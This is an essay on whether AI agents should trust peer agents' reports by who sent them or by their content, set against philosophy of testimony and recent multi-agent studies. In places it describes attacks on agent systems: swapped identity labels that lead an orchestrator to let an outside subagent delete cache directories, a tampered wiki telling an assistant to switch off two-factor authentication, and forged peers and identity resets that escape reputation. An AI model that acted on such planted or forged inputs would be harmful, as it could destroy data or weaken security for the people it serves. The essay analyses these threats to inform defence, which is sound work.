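# Should AI agents trust other agents by source credentials or by content?

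## What it means for one AI agent to take another's word

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, using a language model, which writes text by predicting what comes next. More and more of them work alongside other agents and act on what those agents report, so they have to decide how far to rely on each report. They can judge it by who sent it, by its content, or by both. People face the same choice when they are told something they cannot see for themselves, and philosophers have argued about it for centuries.

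*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a system that takes input from its surroundings, plans and executes several steps, calls outside tools or runs code, and updates its memory according to the outcome. By that definition, a program that reads a server's logs, deletes old files and records what it deleted is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions is not.

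When agents work in a group, one often acts as the orchestrator, which splits up the job, assigns the parts to subagents and decides whose results to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. According to its documentation, Claude delegates a task that fits a subagent's description, and the subagent works on its own and returns its results only to the conversation that started it. The documentation also describes an experimental feature, agent teams, in which a lead assigns tasks and combines results while its teammates message each other directly. A teammate can therefore receive messages from a peer that it neither chose nor instructed.

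Ordinary software, usually called the harness, sits between the agents. It runs the model, delivers its messages, executes its tool calls and controls how much one agent can see of another. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the orchestrator sees a displayed identity for each subagent, consisting of its model and its relationship to the orchestrator. The researchers could change that label without changing the model. Agents from different organisations also need a common format. One protocol that provides this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project, A2A standardises four things: a Task (the unit of work), a Message, an Artifact (whatever the task produced) and an Agent Card (a file with an agent's identity, abilities, address and method of authentication).

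Suppose an agent is freeing storage in a company's computer system. Another agent has been copying the company's database from an old storage volume (a stretch of storage that the system treats as one disk) to a new location. It now reports that the backup has completed, so the old volume can be deleted. Deleting the volume saves money and harms nobody if the report is true, but may destroy the only good copy of the database if it is false.

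### Assertions, arguments and instructions

The peer's sentence contains a bare assertion ("The backup has completed"), a piece of reasoning ("so"), and something close to an instruction ("can be deleted"). *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a study of how people guard against misinformation, separates these by the kind of authority a speaker claims. Someone who asserts something claims to know enough about it to be believed on their word. Philosophers call such a statement testimony. Someone who makes a request claims practical or moral authority, which is supposed to be enough for the hearer to comply.

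You can accept an argument without trusting the speaker. Sperber and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Paul Grice, who noted that when a speaker argues from premises to a conclusion, the premises are "supposed to do the work", not trust in the speaker. Grice also contrasted telling with showing. If a friend shows you the seashell in her pocket, you don't have to take her word for it, as you would if she only told you about it. Similarly, an agent that reports copying a file could attach checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents, for the old copy and the new one. Matching checksums are strong evidence that the copies are the same, whoever computed them.

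The checksums also arrive as text from the peer, so they are only further assertions unless the receiving agent can recompute them. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, an introduction to a talk by Sperber, makes a similar point about human audiences: an argument can persuade people who distrust the speaker, because they can assess its soundness independently of its source, but a speaker can also use an argument to impress or intimidate people who cannot assess it. A technical-looking log may have the same effect on an agent with no access to the storage system.

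Instructions raise a separate question because they are neither true nor false. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules rank above the instructions of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's instructions rank above the user's. Tool output has no authority by default, and the model must treat any instruction inside it as information. This rule covers a peer's report that reaches the agent as tool output. If the report says "delete the old volume", the agent learns that the peer recommends deletion but is not obliged to delete anything.

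A user can give such material authority, but its content still matters. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Even so, OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask, because no normal IT department would issue those directions.

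### Believing a report and acting on it

An agent believes a report when it uses it as a premise in later work. Believing a report goes beyond understanding it, since an agent can understand a report and still reject it. Acting on the report is a further step. The agent in the example may think the backup has very likely completed and still have good reason not to delete the volume, because waiting needlessly costs some storage fees, while a wrong deletion could destroy the company's database. Hossain and colleagues stress that mistakes in execution change the state of the world, sometimes irreversibly, while other mistakes only misrepresent it. Only four of the 85 papers in their survey dealt with attacks at the execution stage.

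OpenAI counts deleting files among the side effects that call for special care, and recommends precautions such as a dry run or a backup before any step the agent cannot undo. If a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI prefers that it suggest archiving them. In the storage example, the backup is the precaution that would make the deletion safe, and the agent is relying on its peer's word that the backup exists.

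An orchestrator can also give a sender power without weighing its statements. Mao and colleagues call this power "operational authority" and trace it through four decisions: who receives the work, who checks it, whose recommendation the orchestrator adopts, and who may change the system. In one of their cases, which resembles the storage example, a user asks an orchestrator to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool, and the tool's script deletes every cache directory (caches hold temporary copies of data). The researchers had reversed the labels, so that a subagent from outside appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator assigned that subagent to run the cleaner. The subagent that really belonged to the family only inspected the script, and a third ran its check after the deletion. The task still ended as a success. Judging the subagents' reports well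 would hardly have helped by then, because the orchestrator had already chosen which one could delete files.

At least under OpenAI's rules, an orchestrator cannot widen its own permissions by delegating. Every subagent must keep to the scope the user agreed to and respect any later order to stop. If the storage agent has no permission to delete the volume, a peer's assurance that deletion is safe does not give it that permission.

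### Sources, credentials and content

The source of a message is the agent, person or organisation that it comes from, or that its label names. In the example, this is the peer that ran the backup. The remaining terms are necessary because a message may not come from whoever its label names.

A credential is any evidence about a source, such as a name, a model label, a certificate, a signature, a rank, or a safety label. The words "storage agent" above the peer's message are a weak credential if anyone with access to the channel can type them. Hossain and colleagues report that agent systems often identify their members by conversational context and role descriptions, both of which an attacker can imitate. OpenAI's message format has a role label that marks a message as coming from a source such as a user or a tool. This label is somewhat harder to fake, because the application sets it and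 the model cannot write it.

Authentication means checking that a message really comes from the source it names. For example, the peer could sign its report with a secret cryptographic key, and the storage agent could verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature would show that somebody holding the secret key signed those exact words, but not whether the report about the backup is true.

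An attestation is a statement, signed by the source or a third party, that something about the source or its product is true. For example, the signer of an Agent Card vouches for what the card lists about an agent, such as its ability to perform backups. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes a standard way to verify these signatures.

A track record is the history of a source's past reports, compared with what turned out to be true. For example, the peer may have reported 200 completed backups, 199 of which engineers later restored successfully. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a partly similar system for groups of language-model agents. It scores every message, records each sender's scores with their times, and calculates how often that sender's messages have crossed a threshold over a given period. However, the scores come from inspecting the messages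 and not from later events, so an agent that lied convincingly could keep a clean record.

Content scrutiny is judging a message by its plausibility, evidence, reasoning or checkable results, regardless of who sent it. In the scoring step of that same system, for example, He and colleagues rate each message for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language, and block it if it does badly on any one of them. "The backup has completed" does well on the other five criteria whether or not any backup exists, but to judge its factual accuracy the agent would have to look at the storage system.

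The same paper's starting claim, that language-model agents treat all incoming messages equally, seems too strong. Mao and colleagues found that changing only a subagent's displayed identity could change how much authority the orchestrator gave it. Agents do respond to information about sources, though not necessarily sensibly.

The agent would like to know how reliable its peer is, meaning how closely the peer's reports follow the truth on a given kind of question. Sperber and colleagues break reliability into competence and benevolence, and point out that both vary with topic and circumstance. For example, you might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, two hundred reports about backups are good evidence about the peer's next backup report, but much weaker evidence about its reports on anything else.

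### Two reports from the same peer

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly an agent expects a claim to be true. The prior is the agent's probability before a report arrives, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. With probabilities written as odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false), posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. For example, an alarm that goes off for 90 per cent of failing disks and 9 per cent of healthy ones has a likelihood ratio of 10. If one disk in a hundred is failing, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The alarm raises them to 10 to 99, a posterior of about 9 per cent.

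Now suppose that, before the storage agent has touched the old volume, the same peer sends another report, this time that the database is damaged beyond repair. The report arrives over the same channel with an equally valid signature. Backups complete every night, but databases are very rarely damaged beyond repair, and this one passed a routine health check an hour ago.

Sperber and colleagues describe what can happen when a report contradicts something the hearer already believes. If the source is unreliable, the hearer can dismiss the report, as most people would if a drunk in the street announced a white elephant around the corner. If the source is authoritative and the earlier belief was only a guess, the hearer can correct the belief, as you would if a man who looks about 22 told you he was 29. But a hearer who is confident in both the source and the earlier belief has to give up one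 of them, and it is not immediately clear which. The storage agent is in that last situation. Either the database has failed, or something is wrong with the peer, which may have misread an error, picked up false information elsewhere or come under an attacker's control.

An agent that wrongly accepts the report of damage might shut down a working service or overwrite a healthy database with an older copy. If it wrongly dismisses the report, other programs might keep writing to a database that can no longer store anything properly. The new report also affects how the agent should treat the earlier one, because a backup made after the damage began may contain the damage too. The old volume that the agent was about to delete could then be the best copy left.

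What should the agent believe about the backup? Is that belief enough to justify the deletion without checking first? Should the agent accept the report of damage as readily as the report of the backup, since the same authenticated peer sent both? What should it do if it thinks the damage is possible but unlikely?

People who favor trusting the source think the agent should accept a peer's report once it has established who the peer is and that the peer is reliable on such matters. People who favor judging the content think the agent should rely on the state of the backup and the database, as far as it can examine them, and ignore whose name is on the report. Others would combine the peer's reliability and the claim's prior plausibility into a single estimate, so the same peer's word may be enough for one claim but not for another.

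## The philosophical debate over accepting testimony

Most philosophical work on testimony concerns what a hearer may believe by default, when she knows nothing about the speaker either way. In an example from Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), a stranger tells you that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. You have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Reductionists think you should suspend belief until you have some reason to think that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. Non-reductionists think you may believe her unless you have a reason not to.

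The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives conditions for both positions. Reductionists hold that you are justified in believing testimony only if (a) you have positive reasons to think it reliable that do not rest on testimony, and (b) you have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason to think the testimony is false or probably false, and it is undefeated if nothing else you know counters it. Non-reductionists require only (b). The name "reductionism" comes from (a), because on that view the justification we get from testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference.

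The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the dispute to two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume held that we rely on witnesses only because we have observed that their reports usually fit the facts, a rule he also applied to reports of miracles. Reid held that trust is a gift of nature, because it is strongest in small children and experience reduces it. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they did.

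### Coady's objection and Fricker's local version

Hume's position requires a lot of evidence, and the philosopher Tony Coady argued in 1992 that nobody has it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If reductionism is true, a hearer may believe what people tell her only if she has established, without relying on anyone's word, that people's reports are generally true.
2. To establish this, she would have to compare a large and varied sample of reports with the facts herself.
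3. Nobody has the time or the means to do so for history, medicine or biology, and most of what passes for checking is really someone else's word.
4. So if reductionism is true, people are hardly ever justified in believing what others tell them.
5. They often are justified, so reductionism is false.

The third premise is the one to examine. A hearer who uses Bill's word to check Alice's must then check Bill, and a hearer who asks Carly about Bill must check Carly too. Coady found that Hume had the same problem, because in several places the evidence Hume describes for the reliability of testimony comes from other people.

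James Van Cleve, a reductionist, replied to Coady that what matters is how many times a person has checked testimony and found it correct, not what share of her beliefs she has checked. Van Cleve has found the beer in the fridge, or the restroom down the hall, thousands of times after someone told him where to look. This is a good answer for everyday reports like these but a weaker one for ancient history, because, as Jennifer Lackey points out, people who report events in Greece 2,500 years ago are very different from people who report what is in the next room.

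Elizabeth Fricker takes this variety as a reason not to assess testimony as a whole. On her view, local reductionism, a hearer needs reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go and see it. After a few such checks, you have a record of his accuracy that doesn't depend on anyone else's word, which avoids Coady's circle.

However, local reductionism makes some ordinary beliefs hard to justify. A visitor in a foreign city who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about the passer-by or about how honestly people there answer such questions. Tim Kenyon, another reductionist, replies that she can still draw on the context. Small children are a harder case, since they have not lived long enough to test their parents' reliability. Fricker exempts them while they are still developing, and Van Cleve accepts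 that their beliefs have only a practical justification.

### Whether default trust is gullible

Fricker's main charge against non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. If hearers have a standing right to believe what they are told, then someone who reads a claim by an unknown blogger is entitled to believe it, as long as they know nothing against the blogger. Fricker argues that this would be irresponsible, so hearers have no such right.

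In Lackey's version of the case, you lack even the background knowledge we have about bloggers. You see some aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt this, but also no reason to think that the marks really are English or that the aliens are sincere.

Both cases rest on an intuition that some non-reductionists don't share. Christopher Green defends these non-reductionists with an analogy from fraud law. A fraud victim can claim to have justifiably relied on the fraudster's story without having had evidence of the fraudster's honesty, but not if the victim had evidence against the story. The analogy shows that the non-reductionist rule is workable. It less clearly shows that the rule is right about belief, because a court also has to decide who should bear the loss, and it may well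 favour a careless victim over a liar.

Fricker also holds that hearers have a duty to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, and that a presumptive right to believe would remove that duty. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that non-reductionists can also require hearers to be alert to warning signs. If both sides accept a duty to monitor, they differ mainly over whether a hearer may believe a speaker after checking for warning signs and finding none, but without any positive reason to trust the speaker.

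Lackey defends a hybrid view in which the hearer and the speaker must each meet a condition. The hearer must have reasons that do not rest on testimony and are at least good enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must be reliable. The reader of the alien notebook fails the first condition. The visitor looking for her hotel probably meets it, so her belief is justified if the passer-by is a reliable guide. Two hearers with the same evidence can therefore differ in whether their beliefs are justified, because only one of them happened to ask a reliable speaker.

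### Burge's argument from intelligible speech

Tyler Burge, in a paper of 1993, tried to derive the default from the nature of reason. His Acceptance Principle says that a person may accept a claim that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Graham reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An intelligible assertion is a sign, though not a certain one, of a rational source. Only something with beliefs and intentions, which uses reasons, can express a claim.
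2. A rational source is a sign, again not a certain one, of truth. A rational being has perception, memory and reasoning that mostly give it true beliefs in normal conditions, and it would not make assertions about matters on which it is incompetent.
3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth.

A perfectly rational person may have good reason to lie. Burge answers this objection by arguing that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's special interests, so a liar works against that function even if lying serves her own interests. A hearer may therefore presume that a rational speaker is sincere unless there is evidence of a special motive.

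Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from reason alone. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but very few do. Speakers also learned much of what they report through perception, and by 2003 Burge no longer held that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. Graham's last doubt concerns sincerity, because even if reason has the function of supporting truth, it may not have the function of passing the truth on to other people.

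### The default, the source and the content

None of these positions amounts to trusting the source or to judging the content. A reductionist's positive reasons can concern either one, and so can a non-reductionist's defeaters. The storage agent from the earlier example, which has to decide whether to believe another agent's reports about a backup and a damaged database, could have evidence of all four kinds:

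| | About the peer | About the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe | The agent has seen the peer's earlier backups restore correctly | Backups on this system complete every night |
| Reason to doubt | An attacker had access to the peer last week | The database passed a health check an hour ago |

Under Burge's default, a hearer can accept a claim if she understands it and sees that someone is presenting it as true. She doesn't need credentials such as the speaker's name, certificate or track record. She also doesn't have to judge whether the claim is plausible first, unless something she already knows counts against it.

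Both camps would probably let the storage agent believe that the backup has completed, since the agent has seen the peer's earlier backups restore correctly. Neither would let it simply accept the report that the database is damaged beyond repair, because the health check gives it a reason for doubt that nothing has yet resolved. The camps disagree about whether the agent may believe an unremarkable claim from a peer it has never dealt with. This case may be common in an open network of agents.

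### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues doubt that people trust by default. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. His participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by TRUE or FALSE. If something distracted them then, they tended to remember false sentences as true, as though they had believed each sentence first and needed a further step to reject it. Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to make the effort to reject the sentence. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

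Sperber and colleagues also argue more generally that people who examine a claim only when the circumstances call for it must already be vigilant, because they have to recognise those circumstances. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust other pedestrians not to walk into us, but we also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks aggressive or distracted. On their account, vigilance is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust.

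They divide vigilance into two kinds. The first, vigilance towards the source, concerns whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Three-year-olds already have some of it. Given a choice, they prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem benevolent.

Vigilance towards content works mainly by checking whether a claim is coherent with what the hearer already believes. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so the hearer can notice a contradiction with little extra effort. Checking content can also change her view of the source. For example, if you are sure that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is only 22, you may trust Lucy less. In a few cases, the content alone is enough to judge whether a claim is true, as when someone says "I am mute" out loud.

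This mainly describes what people do. It bears on what they ought to do only if ordinary practice is a fair guide to the right standard, as Fricker and some others assume.

The main objection is that people are bad at detecting falsehood. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber use this finding from social psychology against reductionism. They argue that if hearers must spot unreliable testimony before they can justifiably believe the rest, they are justified far less often than we suppose. The finding also threatens the claim that vigilance makes communication reliable, since vigilance that misses most lies could hardly do so. Sperber and colleagues concede that it is hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, even for trained observers and even when the speaker is a three-year-old child.

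But besides demeanour, a hearer can consider what the speaker is in a position to know, what the speaker stands to gain, and whether the story makes sense. Sperber and colleagues add that vigilance deters dishonesty, because it benefits speakers less often when audiences check what they say. These points seem a fair reply to the lie-detection experiments, but they do not show that people are good at the other kinds of checking. In 2010, Sperber and colleagues themselves wrote that the most urgent subject for research was how people adjust their trust to the speaker, topic and situation.

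### Whether an AI agent's message is testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent can tell anyone anything, even though it can produce a sentence such as "The backup has completed". In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present language models cannot assert, because assertion in its central form passes on knowledge through cooperation and these models are not cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker takes the hearer's goals into account and is disposed to get things right for them, which Almotahari counts as a form of respect. Almotahari holds that within a joint activity we owe respect to anyone who respects us, and that we owe no such respect to present language models. It would follow that they do not respect us and so are not cooperative speakers.

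His opponents would reject the last step. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn from it in the same way. In their view, what passengers learn depends on whether the words reliably reflect the facts, not on the speaker's attitude. Almotahari suggests that language models might instead resemble reliable clocks, which indicate the time without informing anyone of it.

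Sparrow et al. (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Testimony Gap* by arguing from responsibility. They argue that asserting something is an action, and only a moral agent can answer for an action. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it accountable for the worth of its claims either. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related argument that a person who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it. It also argues that two identical texts can deserve different reactions, because the right reaction depends on how each text was produced.

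Green takes the other side, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A customer who gets a call about suspicious activity on her credit card may be hearing a computer-generated voice. Green sees no point in classifying the belief she forms differently from one she would get from a human caller if the two have the same content and epistemic status, she forms them with the same ability, and the experience is the same for her. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people in practice already treat AI systems' factual statements much like other testimony, checking them where they can and adjusting their trust to the subject. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* offers a third option, which is to model AI systems as testifiers without claiming that they are.

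The classification affects one argument for default trust. Some philosophers hold that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, so you need less justification of your own to believe it. If Sparrow et al. are right, an AI agent cannot take on that responsibility, though a company that vouches for its agent's reports perhaps could. The rest of the debate applies under either classification. Even if the peer's message is more like a clock reading than a statement, the storage agent still has to decide whether to rely on it without evidence that it is accurate. Almotahari likewise takes no side between reductionists and their opponents.

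### Which premises hold between AI agents

Hume, Reid and Coady wrote about people, so any conclusion about two AI agents is an inference from their premises. Reid's premise that people's readiness to believe is matched by a natural readiness to tell the truth carries over badly. Two agents from different companies may have no such match, because one may not have been trained to be as honest as the other expects. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a text-trained model as inheriting the artifacts of human testimony without a participant's standing. The paper predicts that training preserves general features of the practice more consistently than details such as who made a claim and what counted against it. If so, an agent could sound like a careful witness without reliably keeping track of sources and counterevidence.

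Burge's argument applies to any rational source, whether "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob", as Graham puts it, but it also depends on normal conditions. For people, these are the conditions in which language evolved and in which each of us learned to speak. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is presumably its training, much of it on text that people wrote for other people, so messages from other agents may fall outside those conditions. Burge's default of accepting testimony can still apply when conditions change, as long as the hearer has no reason to suspect the change. An agent has such a reason if its developer has warned it that attackers plant text in its inputs.

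Fluency is a bigger problem for Burge. Among people, someone who can talk like a physicist usually knows some physics. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that this doesn't hold for chatbots, because they are trained to produce text in an expert's style whether or not the content is true. In terms of likelihood ratios, a fluent report is then almost as probable if the backup failed as if it completed, so its fluency is hardly evidence. A forged message undermines a different step of Burge's argument, because it may well come from a rational source, the attacker, who is lying.

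Some of Magnus's argument is out of date. He holds that a chatbot has a model of discourse and no independent connection to the world. In one of his examples, from 2023, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that some invented court cases were in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. An agent that can read a disk can check whether a backup has completed, but it can write "The backup has completed" just as fluently without checking.

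Coady's objection is weaker between agents in one respect, because software can check reports with little effort. A storage agent could test thousands of backup reports against the disk and share the results with its copies. But a strict reductionist would not let the agent rely on most of its background knowledge, since a language model learned what a normal backup looks like from text that other people wrote. That would leave the agent with only the results of its own tools. A record of accurate reports may also go out of date quickly. Magnus notes that developers can change a chatbot between one conversation and the next, so a thousand accurate reports may have come from a model that is no longer running.

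Copying also weakens two safeguards people rely on: consulting several sources and tracking reputations. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than consulting one. According to Sperber and colleagues, people who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to be honest, because lying may hurt them later. An agent that exists for a single task, or that its operator can replace with a fresh copy under a new name, may have much less to lose by lying.

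The best default may also depend on the network. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Reliability of testimonial norms in scientific communities*, used a formal model of scientific inquiry to study rules for revising beliefs in response to others' claims. He argues that the reliability of such rules depends strongly on miscommunication and on who communicates with whom. If the same is true of AI agents, a rule that works for an orchestrator and three subagents could fail in an open network of thousands.

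The objection from young children also applies to new agents. A newly started agent has no experience of its peers, and if its operator tells it that they are reliable, that is only more testimony. Goldberg answers that parents screen what their children hear, and so do part of the work of detecting false testimony for them. The software that delivers messages to an agent could likewise block suspect senders or implausible claims. With a good filter, the agent could reasonably believe more than it could verify for itself.

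Lackey's hybrid view seems to apply best to AI agents, because it does not assume that the speaker shares the hearer's nature or upbringing. Her first condition is that the hearer has good reasons to accept the testimony, which a receiving agent can meet with a modest record of checks on its peer. Her second is that the speaker is actually reliable, which the receiving agent cannot bring about. A reliable peer and a compromised one can send the same message with the same signature, so the receiving agent may have to depend on whoever runs the peer to keep it reliable.

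## The case for trusting by source

A person who can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to tell whether the speaker is likely to know. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig bases the case for trusting sources on this difference. He argues that if an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert has them, then it is rational for the layperson to believe it too, even if she has never seen the expert's reasons and could not understand them. This reliance on reasons that only someone else has is epistemic dependence. Hardwig himself, for example, believes that relativity physics is correct, but after a losing struggle with first-year calculus he suspects that he could never grasp the evidence.

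Hardwig also says that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for it is no stronger after she learns about the expert than before. This is hard to reconcile with the likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if experts make such claims more often when the claims are true than when they are false. But his main argument doesn't depend on this point, since she relies on the expert's reasons either way.

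Hardwig says he could learn enough to check some experts, but if he tried to check them all, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable than they are now. He concludes that a rational layperson usually should not make up her own mind where there is expert opinion. She can raise an objection, but only the expert can judge whether it is a good one. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she should suspend belief where she can.

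Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who spent many person-years building equipment, collecting data and searching millions of pictures for 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. An orchestrator that combines the work of several subagents is in much the same position. Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on each other's word must end with someone who has the evidence. If one agent reports, on another's word, that a backup has completed, some agent further back must have checked the disk.

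### The cost of checking and the threat of consequences

Delegation saves little if the delegator repeats the work. Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how language models handle this in a survival game. Each of four agents knows the answer to one puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them volunteers the correct four-part password. An agent can spend a coin to look at a puzzle and solve it. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

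When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models checked about 60 to 85 per cent less than without memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checks, from 6.2 to 5.7. It also had the lowest score in every scenario in which the scripted agent sometimes failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision, not from misplaced trust.

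Hesitation is deadly in the game, so this result is weak evidence about cases where waiting does little harm, such as leaving an old storage volume in place for another day. It does show that trust in a source need not be blind. When the scripted agent failed twice after three good games, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks per game. The models also responded to the timing of failures, not just their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the agent that had failed after two failures in a row, but only 24 per cent after two failures far apart.

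A source can also suffer consequences for a false report. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates an agent's reputation, its public and verifiable history, from trust, the threshold a delegator privately sets for a particular task. Under its scheme of graduated authority, agents with little trust work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), an agent can stake some of its reputation or budget on a claim, and it forfeits the stake if the claim turns out to be confidently wrong.

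How much a reputation score deters an agent from misbehaving depends on what the agent has to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models the new score of an agent that misbehaves and keeps its identity as (1 − λ) × old score + λ × feedback, where λ is the weight given to new feedback. If λ is 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.90 that receives feedback of zero drops to 0.81 and keeps much of the depth of its record. If it returns under a new identity, it loses both the score and the depth. A long record is therefore worth protecting, but an agent with a short one loses little by starting again.

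### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig admits that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks by asking questions. Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), takes up the problem this leaves, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* puts the choice, the novice can try to settle the issue herself or assess the people testifying, and the first is unpromising because training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might have about them:

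- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument or tell how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and never gets a rebuttal in return. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. The sign is even weaker between AI agents because their fluency is weak evidence of expertise.

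Agreement counts for less than it seems to. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not-H)].

Suppose the first bracket is 4. If the second expert follows the first blindly, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, and the total is still 4. The total also stays at 4 if he follows the first expert 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. But if he investigates for himself, and agrees 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false, the total rises to 16. An agent can easily collect agreement from a dozen peers, but it needs a reason to think their errors are independent. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory of peers' reliability, warns that agreement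 among language models may reflect shared biases.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that those authorities consider basic. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a similar portfolio of signed credentials for agents, issued by other agents for particular contexts. These credentials would be as reliable as the issuers' judgement. The ordinary certificates that websites and services use, however, establish who operates a service, not how well it performs, as *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) points out.

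Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. An agent can often find out, for example, that its peer works for a seller and discount the peer's praise of the seller's product. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect, and the same is probably true of a bias that many models have picked up from similar training data.

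Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, even though she would have to grade answers in a field she doesn't understand. He argues that she can, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that this person knows something she does not. Goldman concedes that people often cannot look up a record, as when a juror cannot investigate the expert witnesses.

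Easy-to-run automatic checks give AI agents an advantage here when outcomes come quickly, as when code passes or fails its tests. These checks help much less with advice whose results take years to appear or have many other causes.

### Epistemic Context Learning

In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), Zhou, Song and colleagues tested whether language models can use such records. Like Hardwig, they argue that an agent that cannot tell whether an answer is correct should judge its peers' answers by who gave them rather than by what they say.

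The researchers began with two peers, one that had answered correctly in all five previous rounds and was correct again in the current one, and another that had been wrong every time. They showed the model being tested this history, the current question and both peers' current answers. In some runs, they also included the peers' reasoning. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 86.5 per cent when it could read the peers' reasoning, compared with 64.9 per cent when trained to work alone.

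The model could have done this by learning whom to trust or by picking the better-looking answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by swapping the peers' roles in the final round only, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied on history should have done much worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1 per cent, so the model had mostly ignored the history. When the model saw final answers without reasoning, accuracy fell further, from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent, so history may have counted for a little more there. This is awkward for supporters of trust by source, because a model that judged the current reasoning still did much better than one working alone, even when the record pointed to the wrong peer.

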